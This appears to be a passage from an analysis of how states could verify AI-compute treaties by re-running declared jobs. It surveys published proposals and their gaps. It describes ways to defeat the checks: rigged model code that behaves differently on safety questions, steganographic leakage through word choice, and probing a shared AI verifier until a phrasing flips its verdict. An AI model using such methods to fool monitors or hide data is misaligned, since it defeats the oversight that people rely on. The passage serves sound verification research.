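Treaty researchers, by contrast, mostly want to use re-execution to oversee how states use large numbers of AI chips. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for months. In their framework, a state has to show that its declared work ran as claimed and follows the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. Re-running random prompts, or random stretches of a training run, helps show only that the declared work ran as claimed.

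Even that claim requires declarations to be both faithful and unique. A declaration is faithful if running the declared job produces the claimed result. It is unique if, in practice, nobody could produce a faithful declaration without running the job. An operator that can predict a job's output with little compute can declare the job faithfully without running it. That declaration is not unique, and the operator could use it to account for GPU time spent on secret work.

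Faithfulness matters more for the two states' verdict. If an exact re-run returns the same NO, how the first state arrived at it doesn't affect the verdict. But a declaration can be faithful even if the software is rigged. Baker and colleagues describe code that switches to a safer model whenever it receives a safety-related question. Software that answered NO whenever a certain laboratory's name appeared would do so in both states' runs, so the results would match. The states therefore need to inspect the software before they agree on it.

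Baker and colleagues suggest further tests to rule out false declarations, such as requiring the activations to match, or having the checker supply a value during the job to prove when the job ran. They say it is unclear which tests would be enough. They also expect checks made from outside the chips to suit agreements that, unlike a ban on biological weapons, can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

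Scher and Thiergart use re-running to show that a state has not secretly trained a large model. The state keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors re-run small parts of the declared work at the mutually trusted site. The inspectors then add up the chip time accounted for by the verified work and check whether enough is left for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart expected partial re-running to take one to five years to develop, and they call the trusted computing infrastructure it needs "a tall order". They also consider a mutually trusted AI system, similar to the two states' AI verifier, that evaluates a state's models without revealing them, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI.

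A checker can only sample records that it knows about, and in these schemes the operator writes the list. Cankaya and colleagues propose removing the operator's control over the list by placing devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the checker. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of what the checker receives, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaks. The checker can later challenge any hash, and the operator must then produce the data behind it for a re-run in a secure facility.

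The design has not been tested in practice, and it leaves some ways to hide work. An operator could compute in secret inside the data centre and send out only a small result. The operator could encode that result in the choice of words, because a re-run that accepts small differences leaves about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs producing text at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-execution would close most of this channel.

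A treaty could also work without a shared verdict. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China each run an independent verification effort that draws on declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each could use its own AI model to assess that evidence without needing to re-run the other's jobs, but the two countries would then have to reconcile their verdicts.

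### What a match leaves open

If every re-run matches, the second state knows that the agreed model turned the declared inputs into the declared outputs. The model may still be wrong. If it fails to detect a weapons experiment under an innocent name, it will answer NO on both states' computers and at the trusted site.

The first state may also have done other work on unmonitored computers. Re-execution requires both states to have a copy of the model, so the first state can experiment with it in private. It could submit many versions of its laboratory records, find the wording that changes the answer from YES to NO, and declare only the job that used that wording. The hashes, the seed and the log would all be correct, and the re-run would match in every bit.
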